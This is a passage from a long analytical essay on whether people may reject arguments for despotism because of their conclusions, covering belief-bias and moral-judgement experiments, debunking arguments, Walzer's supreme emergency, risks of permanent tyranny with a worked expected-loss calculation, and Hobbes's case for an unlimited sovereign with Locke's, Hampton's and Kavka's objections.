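| Type of argument | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable conclusion | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable conclusion | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable conclusion | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable conclusion | 8% | 13% | 6% |

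When the conclusion was unbelievable, students rejected between 38 and 54 per cent of the valid arguments. The third experiment repeated the instruction to answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed from the statements given, and the bias remained. So a critic who hates the conclusion of an argument for despotism, and says it "just doesn't follow", may be mistaking a valid argument for an invalid one.

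The students made a worse mistake with conclusions they believed, accepting at least 66 per cent of the invalid arguments for them. The gap between their acceptance of valid and invalid arguments was 38, 49 and 47 percentage points in the three experiments when the conclusion was unbelievable, but only 0, 20 and 24 points when it was believable. Evans and colleagues suggested that people may accept a conclusion they agree with and check the logic only when they disagree. Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, in *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, call this selective scrutiny. If this explanation is right, disbelief makes people reason more carefully. Its main rival is that people misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily, and fall back on belief when the premises neither prove the conclusion nor rule it out.

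That may be too flattering. Chad Dube, Caren Rotello and Evan Heit argued in 2010 that raw percentages are misleading here. They asked people how confident they were in each answer and concluded that a believable conclusion makes people more willing to say "yes" to any argument, valid or not, without changing how well they tell the two apart. Other researchers dispute their analysis. The bias itself has held up better. Robison and Unsworth (2016), in *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias*, tested 157 people and again found that they answered more slowly and less accurately when logic and belief conflicted.

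These experiments do not count against rejecting an argument because its conclusion is false, since the students had to assume that the premises were true. Their mistake was to confuse disbelief in the conclusion with a fault in the logic. Outside the laboratory, somebody could accept that the cigarette argument is valid and reason that, since cigarettes are addictive, one of its premises is false. This is good reasoning, and the false premise is easy to find because some addictive things are cheap.

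### Harsher scrutiny for the other side

Most political arguments are not valid as stated, so readers must judge how much support a reason gives. Edwards and Smith (1996) studied how opinions affect this judgment in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*. They recorded students' views on a range of issues, then four to six weeks later gave 54 of them fourteen short arguments, one for each side of seven issues. One argument was that the death penalty should be abolished because it risks killing innocent people. The opposing argument was that it should be kept because an executed criminal will never commit another crime. Edwards and Smith asked the students to rate how well each conclusion followed from its premise, and warned them not to confuse this with whether they agreed.

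On five of the seven issues, students with strong opinions rated the opposing argument about half as strong as the one on their own side. They also spent longer reading it. When Edwards and Smith asked them to list their thoughts, they wrote mostly objections to the conclusions they disliked. The two exceptions were death sentences for murderers under sixteen and random alcohol checks on drivers, which the students said they knew relatively little about.

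In a second study, 85 students with similar factual knowledge of the death penalty read only the argument against it. Among the students who disagreed with the argument, those with stronger feelings rated it lower and listed more objections, but they often reworded the same objection.

Edwards and Smith do not think this behaviour is simply irrational. Searching an argument for faults takes effort, and it makes sense to spend that effort on arguments for improbable conclusions, where faults are likely. A physicist who gets an impossible reading checks the instrument. But this defence works only if people already had good grounds for finding the conclusion improbable, and Edwards and Smith doubt that most people form their views on abortion that way. Repeating an objection also doesn't strengthen the case against an argument.

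Taber and Lodge (2006), in *Motivated Skepticism in the Evaluation of Political Beliefs*, found the same harsh treatment of opposing arguments in experiments on affirmative action and gun control. They also reported that people's opinions became more extreme after reading both sides, especially among the politically sophisticated. But Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock published three large survey experiments in 2020 and found no sign that opposing evidence pushed people further away from it. People seem to judge opposing arguments harshly while remaining open to persuasion by them, so an advocate of despotism who meets a hostile audience can't dismiss its objections as mere prejudice.

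### Judgements that depend on the order of the questions

In *Philosophers' biased judgments persist despite training, expertise and reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015) examined whether philosophers' training protects them from such influences. They tested 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. All the participants judged a case in which a person saves five people from a runaway boxcar by switching it to a sidetrack, where it kills one. They also judged one in which the person saves the five by pushing a man into the boxcar's path, or by dropping him into it through a trapdoor.

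When the switch case came first, 24 per cent rated switching and pushing as equally bad, compared with 45 per cent when it came second. For the trapdoor case, the figures were 46 and 70 per cent. Philosophers shifted about as much as non-philosophers. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made half the participants wait fifteen seconds and consider other versions of each case, but this didn't reduce the order effect. Among 99 professors who specialised in ethics, 26 per cent gave equal ratings in one order and 56 per cent in the other.

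No experiment can measure how often moral revulsion misleads people in general, because there is no agreed list of right answers. But the effect of order sets a minimum for the question about switching and pushing. At least 21 per cent of these people would have answered it differently if the cases had come in the other order. If the question has a right answer, each of them would have been wrong in one of the two orders.

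The strongest reactions also changed the least. On a seven-point scale of badness, the rating of the switch case rose from 3.2 to 4.2 when it came second, but the rating of pushing fell only from 5.5 to 5.2. If judgements about political power follow the same pattern, a reader who has just heard about a tyrant will judge a general's temporary emergency powers too harshly, while a reader led gradually to tyranny through milder cases will judge it only a little less harshly. This is speculation, and a stable judgement can still be wrong.

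*Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (Schwitzgebel and Cushman 2012) reported that the order of the cases also changed which general principles philosophers endorsed. One was the doctrine of double effect, which holds that killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect. 62 per cent of philosophers endorsed it after one order and 46 per cent after the other. In the 2015 study the figures were 59 and 62 per cent, which is no real difference. Philosophers' principles may therefore be steadier than their judgements of single cases, though that study also found that hearing about the push rather than the trapdoor affected their view of a different principle.

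Horvath and Wiegmann (2021), in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, compared ethicists with laypeople in a large online study of five kinds of bias. The ethicists showed some of the biases, but in some cases had a slight advantage over the laypeople.

Zachary Horne and Jonathan Livengood also objected that people may learn something from the first case and sensibly apply it to the second, which could explain part of the shift. This explanation is less convincing for philosophers, because 77 per cent of those Schwitzgebel and Cushman surveyed said they already knew about trolley problems like these and the doctrine of double effect.

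### Can psychology discredit a moral judgement?

The philosophers Peter Singer and Joshua Greene used evidence of this kind to attack moral intuitions directly. In 2001 Greene and his colleagues scanned people's brains while they considered dilemmas. Areas associated with emotion were more active when the harm was close and physical, as in pushing a man to his death. Singer added an evolutionary explanation in 2005. For nearly all of human history people could kill one another only at close range, so they evolved a strong aversion to doing that, and had no occasion to evolve one to throwing switches. Their argument runs roughly like this:

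1. People condemn pushing more than switching because only pushing sets off an inherited aversion to close physical violence.
2. Whether a killing involves close physical violence makes no moral difference.
3. So the extra condemnation of pushing is a response to something morally irrelevant, and nobody should rely on it.

Singer and Greene concluded that people should trust such reactions less and give more attention to consequences. Philosophers call this a debunking argument because it explains a belief in a way that removes the reason to trust it.

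The claim that physical force affects moral judgement is well supported. Schwitzgebel and Cushman's participants rated pushing the man 5.3 for badness and dropping him through a trapdoor 4.5, although his death is the means of saving the others in both cases. In 2022 Bence Bago and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment of Greene's with more than 27,000 people in 45 countries, and found the effect of physical force in every group of cultures they compared. Psychologists also used to report that a bad smell or a dirty desk could make people's moral judgements harsher, but that claim has much weaker support. Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin pooled published and unpublished studies in 2015 and found a very small effect, and there may be no effect once one allows for other failed experiments that went unpublished. McPherson's worry about disgust therefore needs qualifying, because passing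 disgust has little effect on moral judgement, though lasting disgust at a group or practice may still have a large one.

Selim Berker replied to Singer and Greene in 2009 that their argument depends almost entirely on line 2. That line is a moral judgement, and no brain scan supports it. People accept it because it seems obvious, so the argument against trusting intuitions itself relies on an intuition. The two cases also differ in other ways. The man on the bridge dies because the rescuer uses his body to stop the boxcar, whereas the man on the sidetrack is merely in the way, and many philosophers think this difference matters.

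Greene answered that psychology still contributes something, because people often don't know what they are responding to. A jury that learns its verdicts have followed the defendants' skin colour has a reason to distrust those verdicts. It also needs the premise that skin colour is irrelevant to guilt, but nobody disputes that. Greene is right about the jury, but in the boxcar case the moral premise is part of what people disagree about.

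Guy Kahane objected in 2011 that evolutionary debunking is hard to limit to the intuitions utilitarians reject. Evolution also explains why people think pain is bad, and utilitarians need that belief. If an evolutionary origin discredits the aversion to pushing one person to his death to save five, a utilitarian must explain why it doesn't also discredit the belief that pain is bad. Kahane and colleagues also reported in 2015 that people who approve of sacrificing one person for five show no special concern for humanity as a whole. So someone who calmly accepts a terrible conclusion has not necessarily reasoned more impartially than someone who recoils from it.

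Even a successful debunking argument removes support for a belief but does not show that it is false, as in del Rio's coin example. A proponent who debunks the dislike of despotism still has to show that despotism is justified.

### Is revulsion at despotism different?

An advocate of despotism could try to debunk our revulsion at it. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm argued in 1999 that hunter-gatherers commonly unite against anyone who tries to dominate the band, first by ridiculing him, then by walking away, and occasionally by killing him. The advocate could then suggest that people today inherited their hatred of tyrants from those bands, and that it is misplaced in a country of fifty million that needs firm direction.

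For this to work, the advocate needs a counterpart to Singer and Greene's line 2, namely that it makes no moral difference whether anybody can stop a ruler who is harming people. That is not credible. A bully whom nobody can stop is dangerous in a band of thirty, and he is dangerous for the same reasons in a country, where he can hurt far more people. Revulsion at such a ruler may be inherited and still be a reaction to something that matters morally.

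Opponents of despotism also have evidence that does not depend on anyone's feelings. In 1958 Mao Zedong's government forced Chinese farmers into communes. Local officials greatly exaggerated their harvests because they were afraid to disappoint their superiors, so the state took too much of the grain. The defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the policy in a private letter to Mao in July 1959. Mao dismissed him and purged others who shared his doubts, and the famine continued for about two more years. Most estimates of the death toll are between 15 and 45 million. The economist Amartya Sen observed that no functioning democracy with a free press has had a major famine. He thought this was because newspapers report hunger and governments that face elections cannot ignore it.

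In a 2005 study, Benjamin Jones and Benjamin Olken tested whether individual rulers affect economic growth. They examined 57 national leaders who died in office from illness or accident, because the timing of such deaths has little to do with the state of the economy. Growth tended to change after the deaths of autocrats, especially those with few constraints on their power, sometimes for the better and sometimes for the worse. They found no such effect in democracies. A country with an unchecked ruler takes a risk on who he turns out to be, and it has no way to remove him if he turns out to be Mao.

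So revulsion at despotism is better supported than revulsion at a thought experiment about ten trillion people, or the disgust that Bentham wrote against. But countries often fall under despots because they were already poor or at war, so some of the suffering would have happened anyway. The historical evidence also comes from ordinary famines, wars and recessions, so it is very good evidence that unchecked rulers do great harm, but weaker evidence that nothing could ever be worse.

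### Monstrous conclusions that people accepted

People have also talked themselves out of revulsion that they should have trusted. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court ruled by eight votes to one that Virginia could sterilise Carrie Buck, a young woman in a state institution, without her consent. Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes appealed to consistency. He reasoned that if the state may call on its best citizens to die in war, it may demand a lesser sacrifice from people who burden it. He also thought the principle behind compulsory vaccination was broad enough to cover "cutting the Fallopian tubes."

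Holmes also relied on the premises that Buck was feeble-minded and that she would pass this on to her children. The legal historian Paul Lombardo later found that Buck and her daughter had both done perfectly well at school, and that Buck had become pregnant because of a rape. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under laws of this kind. Justice Pierce Butler cast the only vote against the ruling. He wrote no opinion, so nobody can be sure of his reasons, though some historians point to his Catholicism. As far as the court's published record shows, he rejected the conclusion without naming a false premise, and the eight justices who accepted Holmes's argument were wrong.

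In the winter of 1932–33, Lev Kopelev, a young communist who later became a Soviet dissident, helped confiscate grain from Ukrainian villages. In his memoirs he describes how painful it was to hear the children screaming, and how he told himself not to give in to "debilitating pity", because the future of socialism depended on the grain. Millions starved. Kopelev's pity was the right response, but his theory led him to treat it as weakness.

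The good surprises about women and animals extended protection to them, and the bad ones took it away from Carrie Buck and the Ukrainian peasants. Inoculation was a good surprise that doesn't fit this pattern. During the Boston smallpox epidemic of 1721, the physician Zabdiel Boylston deliberately infected healthy people to give them a milder case of the disease. Many Bostonians thought this monstrous, and somebody threw a bomb into the house of Cotton Mather, the minister who had promoted it. About 2 per cent of the people Boylston inoculated died, compared with about 14 per cent of those who caught smallpox in the usual way.

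The Bostonians could find out that their revulsion was mistaken because Boylston had inoculated only a few hundred people and anyone could compare the deaths among the inoculated and the uninoculated. If inoculation had proved more deadly, the town could have stopped him. A person who comes to believe in animal rights can likewise change their mind later. A mistake is harder to detect and reverse once people act on an argument for despotism, because the despot can arrest those who count the dead and his subjects cannot remove him. It may therefore be reasonable to think such a conclusion slightly more likely than not and still refuse to act on it, since giving the general unlimited power requires much more than 52 per cent confidence that he deserves it.

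## Arguments that despotism is the lesser evil

The general's staff could answer that nobody deserves unlimited power and that they would hate to live under it. But they could argue that a disease spreading from the ports will kill most of the country unless one man can close roads, seize medicines and confine people without asking a court. They conclude only that his rule would be less bad than the deaths. Shigalyov reasons similarly when he despairs of his result and insists that there is no other solution. Nick Bostrom's case for worldwide surveillance and some arguments for giving one body control over artificial intelligence also rest on such comparisons.

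The staff don't deny that despotism is terrible, so a critic can't refute their argument by saying so. A patient can't refute a surgeon who recommends amputation by pointing out that losing a leg is horrible. He has to say that the leg will heal, that a drug would work, or that he would rather die. Likewise, the critic has to claim either that some alternative is no worse than despotism or that despotism would be wrong even if every alternative were worse.

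Few people are as sure of either claim as they are that despotism is bad. Suppose the staff's argument has two independent premises, and a reader is 90 per cent sure of each. If the reader began 99 per cent sure that the conclusion was false, ruling out the combination of true premises and a false conclusion leaves them 95 per cent sure. But if they began only 60 per cent sure that despotism is worse than the epidemic, the same step leaves them 22 per cent sure. Rejecting an argument because of its conclusion therefore works well when someone praises despotism, but poorly when they only prefer it to mass death.

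### Three claims in conflict

The disagreement comes down to three claims, each of which many people find plausible:

1. Only despotic control will avert the catastrophe.
2. Nobody may ever accept despotic control.
3. Nobody may ever accept a catastrophe that people could avert.

If the first claim is true, no one can avert the catastrophe without accepting control. Any two of the claims therefore make an argument against the remaining one. The general's staff use the first and third to reject the ban on despotism. Someone who believes the staff about the disease but keeps the ban must sometimes let a catastrophe happen.

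A critic may accept both moral claims and deny that only despotic control will work. This is often the right answer, but the critic needs factual evidence for it. The critic could point out that courts can review a quarantine without ending it. The early Roman Republic appointed dictators in emergencies for at most six months, so a state can concentrate power without making it permanent. But if the critic is wrong about the disease, other people will die as a result.

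Revulsion cannot settle which of the three claims to give up. People's revulsion at tyranny supports the second claim, and their revulsion at mass death supports the third. The first claim is a question of fact, which revulsion cannot answer.

One philosophical position would let all three stand. Walzer's *Political Action* (1973) begins with a dispute between the philosophers Thomas Nagel and R. B. Brandt. Nagel suspected that a person forced to choose between upholding an important moral principle and averting a looming disaster might do wrong either way, and Brandt thought this impossible. If Nagel is right, a country that faces such a choice has no innocent option. But the minister with the general's decree on her desk must still sign it or refuse, and she can't decide which from Nagel's view alone.

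### The absolute view

An absolutist keeps the ban on despotism whatever the consequences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of Dirty Hands*, absolutists usually defend only a few prohibitions, such as those on intentionally killing the innocent, on rape and, for some, on torture. Augustine, Aquinas and Kant held views of this kind. Their opponents are usually absolutists about something too, according to the same entry, since a utilitarian allows no exceptions to the rule of producing the best outcome.

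The obvious objection is that the absolutist must allow a catastrophe even if breaking the rule once would certainly prevent it. Cook notes in a thesis on the subject that some absolutists accept this.

They can say that some things should not be done even to survive. Hanna Levy-Haas, who survived the concentration camp at Belsen, recorded in her diary an argument with a fellow prisoner who held that the need to survive had displaced morality there. She rejected this because it meant betraying her principles "in the interests of saving one's skin." But Levy-Haas was risking her own life for her principles, while a minister who refuses the general on the same ground risks the lives of millions of people who may not share those principles.

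The absolute view also has trouble with risk. Raising an army could lead to despotism through a military coup, and letting a prime minister rule by decree during a flood could lead to it too. An absolutist who forbids everything that might end in despotism must forbid armies. If he permits small risks, he has to say how small, and his rule loses the advantage of needing no weighing.

### The threshold view

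Many philosophers keep the prohibition but allow exceptions when obeying it would have bad enough consequences. On this view, called threshold or moderate deontology, an official may not frame one innocent man to save five people but perhaps may do so to save a million.

Hurd's *The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) reports the American legal philosopher Larry Alexander's objection that such thresholds are arbitrary and that philosophers add them only to escape embarrassing counterexamples. If unlimited rule is permissible when it saves a million people, it is hard to see why it is forbidden when it saves 999,999. A defender can answer that many real distinctions have blurred edges. Some men are bald and others aren't, even though no single hair makes the difference. This answers the complaint about one extra life, but it gives no reason to put the blurred region near a million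 instead of near a thousand.

The British philosopher W. D. Ross held that every duty has some weight and that the agent must balance them. The threshold is then the point where the duties on one side begin to outweigh those on the other. This explains why there is a threshold, but it also makes despotism one very great evil among others, so the critic must again compare it with the catastrophe.

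People who judge by consequences alone can still support a firm rule against granting unlimited power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* describes theories that judge rules or character traits by their consequences, and judge individual acts only by those rules or traits. Since people who want power tend to exaggerate emergencies, the rule might save more lives over a century than case-by-case judgement would, even if it leads to deaths in one real emergency. This defence weakens as the emergency grows, because nobody can benefit from the rule later if the emergency kills everyone.

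Imaginary emergencies can also mislead. In the late 1970s the American philosopher Henry Shue opposed torture but allowed that it might be permissible in an extreme case, such as when a prisoner knows where a ticking bomb is. Nearly thirty years later he criticised his own concession as a visit to "dreamland". Someone telling the story can stipulate that the police have the right man and that he will talk in time, but real police officers can't assume either. In their story about the epidemic, the staff likewise stipulate that the general's measures will work and that nothing milder would.

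### Supreme emergency and dirty hands

Michael Walzer has the best-known account of when leaders may cross such a line. In *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), he argued that Britain was justified in bombing German cities until roughly the end of 1941, although the bombing deliberately killed civilians and was gravely immoral. A Nazi victory was then likely enough, and would have been terrible enough, to create a "supreme emergency". He thought the later bombing of Germany and the atomic attacks on Japan had no such justification.

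Walzer's earlier article, from 1973, had set a lower standard. In its examples, one politician promises a corrupt ward boss school construction contracts in return for votes, and another has a suspect tortured to save hundreds of people from hidden bombs. By 2004 Walzer allowed such acts only when a community's survival was at stake. A critic of emergency powers could cite the 1973 examples to show that even a careful thinker may allow such acts when the danger is much less than catastrophic.

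Walzer calls these cases "dirty hands" because the leader does the right thing and is still guilty of a wrong. The Canadian philosopher Kai Nielsen thought this was confused. In his view, the leader should choose the lesser evil and may feel guilty without being guilty. Their disagreement matters here because Walzer also thought that a leader with dirty hands should be punished. British voters were still able to remove Churchill from office, and did so in 1945, though not because of the bombing. A despot who takes power in an emergency also takes it from the courts and voters who might have punished him. A minister who relies on Walzer to justify emergency rule should therefore insist on keeping some body that can end it and judge what the ruler did, which means she is no longer proposing despotism.

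Whether an emergency could justify despotism also depends on what it threatens. The *Dirty Hands* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that Walzer tends not to distinguish the lives of a community's members from the continuation of its way of life. Despotism might save the lives, but if leaders may do terrible things only to preserve a free people's way of life, they can't preserve it by handing that people over to a permanent despot.

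*Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* asks whether the doctrine is neutral, so that an enemy could invoke it too. If it is, the admiral's staff may use it as freely as the general's. Walzer was suspicious when terrorists claimed to have no alternative, but he did not show the same suspicion towards governments. He wrote of the terrorists' claim that "'Last resort' has only a notional finality". Critics of the general can apply Walzer's test to him and ask which milder measures he tried, in what order, and what happened.

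In *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster*, Primoratz finds Walzer's standard too vague and proposes a stricter one, under which deliberately killing civilians is "almost absolutely wrong". A similar standard for despotism would answer most of the arguments rulers actually make, which concern riots, strikes and lost wars. It would not answer the argument that humanity will die out without despotism.

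### A tyranny that never ends

Even a terrible government may seem better than extinction, because extinction is permanent and governments eventually fall. But this argument depends on the government in question falling too.

In *The totalitarian threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan asked why the totalitarian regimes of the twentieth century were so short-lived. Hitler's lasted less than thirteen years, the Soviet Union killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and China relaxed after Mao. In a draft passage on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan attributes much of this to succession. A totalitarian state needs successors who believe in the system, but while freer countries exist, it must expose those successors to outside ideas or fall behind its rivals. A world government would have no rivals, so he considered movement towards one the great political danger, and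 he considered any technology that solved the succession problem the great technological danger. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could be such a technology, since a regime could more easily make AI supporters permanently loyal than human ones.

In a passage quoted by Econlib (2008), Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a totalitarian world government will arise in the next thousand years and last for at least a thousand. He called the figure guesswork and said he had never lost a night's sleep over the prospect. But he warned that exaggerated fears of doom might become the reason for creating such a government, and that unification might be more dangerous than the threats it was meant to remove. *Democratising Risk* uses the term "response risk" for the general danger that a response to a threat to humanity does more harm than good.

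In *The precipice*, the philosopher Toby Ord (2020) classes both extinction and permanent tyranny as existential catastrophes. The category covers anything that destroys humanity's long-term potential, including "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". The two need not be equally bad, but under this classification the staff cannot count extinction as a permanent loss and tyranny as a passing one.

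How bad a tyranny would be depends heavily on how long it would last. If it had a 1 per cent chance of collapsing in each century, it would have about a 90 per cent chance of lasting a thousand years, the length in Caplan's estimate, and would last ten thousand years on average. That is longer than recorded history, but only a hundredth of the time available if humanity could otherwise flourish for a million years. A tyranny that destroys nearly all of humanity's potential, as Ord's category requires, must be far more stable. No regime has come close to that stability, and according to 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism*, such an outcome is not particularly likely, because a regime would face serious technical obstacles and resistance from its own citizens and the rest of the world.

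### Eighty extinctions against 196 tyrannies

Cold War writers often asked whether it was better to be "red" or dead. McMahan (1986) objected that the actual choice was between policies that each carried some risk of both Soviet domination and nuclear war. Someone who had decided which outcome was worse therefore still had to compare the risks.

Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 10 per cent chance of extinction without despotic control and a 2 per cent chance with it. If humanity survives under control, there is a 20 per cent chance that the control becomes a permanent tyranny. Out of a thousand such worlds, 100 would go extinct without control. With control, 20 would go extinct, and 196 of the 980 survivors would end in permanent tyranny.

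Control therefore prevents 80 extinctions and creates 196 tyrannies. It has the lower expected loss only if the 196 tyrannies are together less bad than the 80 extinctions, which means that each must be less than 80 ÷ 196, or about 41 per cent, as bad as an extinction. In general, if control lowers the risk of extinction from *p* to *r* and brings a chance *q* of permanent tyranny among the survivors, the break-even figure is:

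(p − r) ÷ ((1 − r) × q)

These probabilities are factual inputs, and evidence can move them. The table changes one at a time.

| Factual input | Evidence that could move it | A different value | New break-even figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without control, 10% | Near misses, and how earlier forecasts of the same danger turned out | 5% | 15% |
| Extinction risk under control, 2% | How well existing despotisms have contained similar dangers | 6% | 21% |
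| Chance of permanent tyranny under control, 20% | How often emergency rulers have stepped down, and whether rival states would remain | 10% | 82% |
| Chance of permanent tyranny without control, 0% | Whether despots are gaining power anyway | 5% | 53% |

The 2 per cent figure is especially suspect because it depends on a ruler whom nobody can criticise handling a dangerous technology well. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least sixty people. Officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government admitted the truth only in 1992.

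There is less evidence for the 20 per cent, since no world government has ever existed. A writer on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy guessed that even under a world government, the chance of global totalitarianism within a century or two would be far below 50 per cent. Caplan's 5 per cent can't simply replace the 20, because it covers futures with and without a world government, and he thought a world government raised the danger.

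### What evidence cannot decide

How bad permanent tyranny is compared with extinction is mainly a moral question, though it also depends on evidence about how much the regime's subjects would suffer. Someone who cares only about people alive today may think tyranny well below 41 per cent as bad as extinction, since most of them would survive it. Someone who cares about all future generations will think extinction far worse than the deaths it causes, because it also prevents countless good lives. But permanent tyranny spoils those lives too, so a proponent who counts future generations when judging extinction must also count them when judging tyranny. If a free future is worth 1, extinction 0, and a future of equal length and population under tyranny *v*, then tyranny is 1 − *v* times as bad as extinction. Control is the better bet in the example only if *v* is more than 0.59. Ord describes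 a locked-in dystopia as having little or no value, which would make control the worse bet by a wide margin. If life under the despot would be worse than never existing, *v* is negative and permanent tyranny is worse than extinction.

The calculation also leaves out the harm of despotism that eventually ends. If, under control, the 784 worlds that avoid both disasters first go through a despotism 2 per cent as bad as extinction, the break-even figure falls from 41 to 33 per cent.

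Whether to minimise expected loss at all is another moral question. An absolutist rejects the method. Someone who distrusts every attempt to rank the two disasters might want the smallest chance of suffering either, and should then refuse control, because the combined chance is 10 per cent without it and 21.6 per cent with it.

The staff must also show that despotic control is better than every alternative, and doing nothing is often the weakest one. Suppose a treaty with inspections would cut the risk of extinction to 5 per cent and carry a 2 per cent chance of permanent tyranny if humanity survives. In a thousand worlds, the treaty would lead to 50 extinctions and 19 tyrannies. Despotic control would prevent 30 more extinctions than the treaty but create 177 more tyrannies, so it is the lesser evil only if permanent tyranny is less than 17 per cent as bad as extinction.

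## Three arguments for absolute power and where critics found the fault

Thomas Hobbes also recommended unlimited power as the lesser evil. He fled to Paris in 1640, wrote *Leviathan* there around the time of the English civil wars, and published it in 1651. In it he concedes that people can imagine many bad consequences of unlimited power, but says that without it they face a perpetual war of every man against his neighbour, which is much worse. Critics have had more than three centuries to find the fault in his argument. They have also examined two later arguments, one leading from self-mastery to tyranny, which Isaiah Berlin traced through the history of philosophy, and one for coercive government, which started from the example of cattle on a shared pasture.

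### Hobbes and the undivided sovereign

Hobbes's argument runs roughly like this:

1. People are about equally able to kill one another, and they often want the same things.
2. Without a common power to frighten them all, nobody can count on the others' restraint, so everybody has reason to strike first, and the result is war.
3. Promises to keep the peace are worthless unless some power enforces them.
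4. So people need a power strong enough to enforce their promises.
5. If somebody else limits or shares that power, either the limiter is the real sovereign or the two will fight.
6. So the power must be unlimited and undivided.
7. The worst that an unlimited sovereign does is less bad than war.
8. So everybody has good reason to submit to an unlimited and undivided sovereign.

Hobbes thinks equality makes war more likely. In *Of Man*, the first part of *Leviathan*, he argues that people of equal ability have equal hopes of getting what they want, so two people who want something they cannot share become enemies. Even a farmer who wants only his own field has reason to attack an ambitious neighbour before the neighbour attacks him. An agreement between them won't help because nobody can enforce it, and "covenants, without the sword, are but words".

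Line 5 is the step from a strong government to an unlimited one. Hobbes says that anyone who wants to limit the sovereign must submit to a power that can limit him, and that power is greater than the sovereign. If the law binds the sovereign, a judge with authority over him must apply it. That judge then needs a judge too, and so on without end, unless the series stops at someone whom nobody judges.

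The sovereign in line 8 need not be a despot, since Hobbes allowed that it could be an assembly, even one of all the citizens. He preferred a king, but in the preface to *De Cive*, an earlier statement of his theory, he admitted that the superiority of monarchy was the one claim in the book that he had shown to be probable rather than proved.

Some of Hobbes's first critics accepted his conclusion. Sir Robert Filmer, who traced the power of kings to Adam's authority over his children, supported absolute monarchy but rejected Hobbes's premises. He wrote in 1652 that he praised Hobbes's building but disliked his foundation.

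### Locke's lions

John Locke attacked line 7. According to *A Political Treatise for the Ages*, a University of Maryland web page, he wrote his two treatises of government against the absolutism of Charles II and James II and the theories behind it, and published them in 1689, after William and Mary had taken the throne. Filmer was his main target, but one passage of the *Second Treatise of Government* applies equally to Hobbes. Locke imagines people leaving the state of nature and agreeing that all but one of them should obey laws. He writes that they would be foolish enough to guard against polecats and foxes and yet "think it safety, to be devoured by lions". He adds that a person exposed to the arbitrary power of one man who commands 100,000 others is much worse off than one exposed to the arbitrary power of 100,000 separate men.

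Line 7 is what this report calls a buried premise. Hobbes states it only briefly, after a long and vivid account of life without government. He supports it mainly by arguing that a king's wealth and strength come from his subjects, so the king gains nothing by ruining them. Locke grants that an absolute ruler will keep his subjects from killing one another, but compares him to a farmer who does the same for his animals because they bring him profit.

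However, the image of the lion does not show that line 7 is false. The historian Charles Carlton estimates that the civil wars killed about 190,000 people in England, nearly 4 per cent of the population. Most estimates of the deaths in the famine under Mao fall between 2 and 7 per cent of China's population. War and unchecked rulers can evidently kill on the same scale, and people who submit to a ruler cannot be sure beforehand how he will rule.

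Locke's better point is that Hobbes compares absolute rule only with having no government. Locke recommended a third option, a government that makes laws, obeys them, and loses its authority if it betrays the people's trust. If such a government can keep the peace, nobody needs to decide whether an absolute ruler is worse than no government. But Hobbes denies in line 5 that it can, so Locke's objection depends on refuting that line.

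### The rebel's catechism and the circle of checks

Line 8 also fits badly with Hobbes's reason for submitting to a sovereign, which is to stay alive. Hobbes holds that nobody can give up the right to defend his own life. A condemned man may resist the executioner, and subjects owe obedience only while the sovereign can protect them. But then each subject has to judge whether the sovereign is still protecting him. Bishop John Bramhall saw this in 1658 and called *Leviathan* a "rebel's catechism".

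The American philosopher Jean Hampton developed the objection in *Hobbes and the Social Contract Tradition* (1986). She argued that if subjects always keep the right to judge when obedience endangers them, they have only lent the ruler their power, and he stays in office as long as enough of them find him useful. On her reading, Hobbes's own premises rule out the absolute sovereign, much as Shigalyov's result contradicted his starting point. A defender of Hobbes might answer that a man struggling with the executioner is no threat to the state. But Hobbes also allows rebels who face death to join together and defend one another, which gives a large rebellion a right to continue once it has begun.

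Gregory Kavka, another American philosopher, published *Hobbesian Moral and Political Theory* in the same year. He accepted much of what Hobbes says about the dangers of anarchy, but thought it supported limited government, because separate institutions can check one another without any being supreme.

This answers the argument about an endless series of judges. The series must end in an unlimited power only if each power is checked solely by the one above it. In the United States, the president can veto a bill, Congress can override the veto or remove the president, the Supreme Court can strike down the law, and the president and Senate choose the judges. Each is "greater" than another in some respect, but none is greatest overall. Hobbes moves from "greater in the power to limit this act" to "greater altogether", and a reader who misses the change in meaning will find line 5 convincing.

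Hobbes still has the second half of line 5, that institutions which share power will fight. He blamed the English war on the belief that the king, the Lords and the Commons each had a part of the sovereignty. The historical record is against him here, though not as heavily as admirers of constitutions sometimes suppose:

- The Dutch Republic, whose provinces each claimed to be sovereign, was about seventy years old when *Leviathan* appeared and lasted until 1795.
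- Britain has divided power between crown, ministers, Parliament and courts since 1689, with no civil war on the scale of the 1640s.
- The United States has had its constitution since 1789, but the states and the federal government did fight over their powers, and at least 600,000 people died.
- France had a much stronger monarchy than England, and it too had a civil war, the Fronde, while Hobbes was living in Paris.

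Comparisons across many countries also partly support Hobbes. Håvard Hegre and colleagues reported in 2001 that between 1816 and 1992 civil wars were more common in countries that were partly democratic and partly autocratic than in firm democracies or harsh autocracies. James Vreeland objected in 2008 that the usual measure of regimes counts some political violence as a sign of a mixed regime, which automatically produces part of this pattern. A follower of Hobbes can therefore say that a badly divided state is dangerous, but not that every divided state is, as line 5 requires.

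He could reply that stable states do have a sovereign, such as the British Parliament or whoever can amend the American constitution. "Sovereign" then means whoever has final authority under the rules. Line 6 may be true in that sense, but voters can replace most of the people who hold this power, which they couldn't do with a despot.

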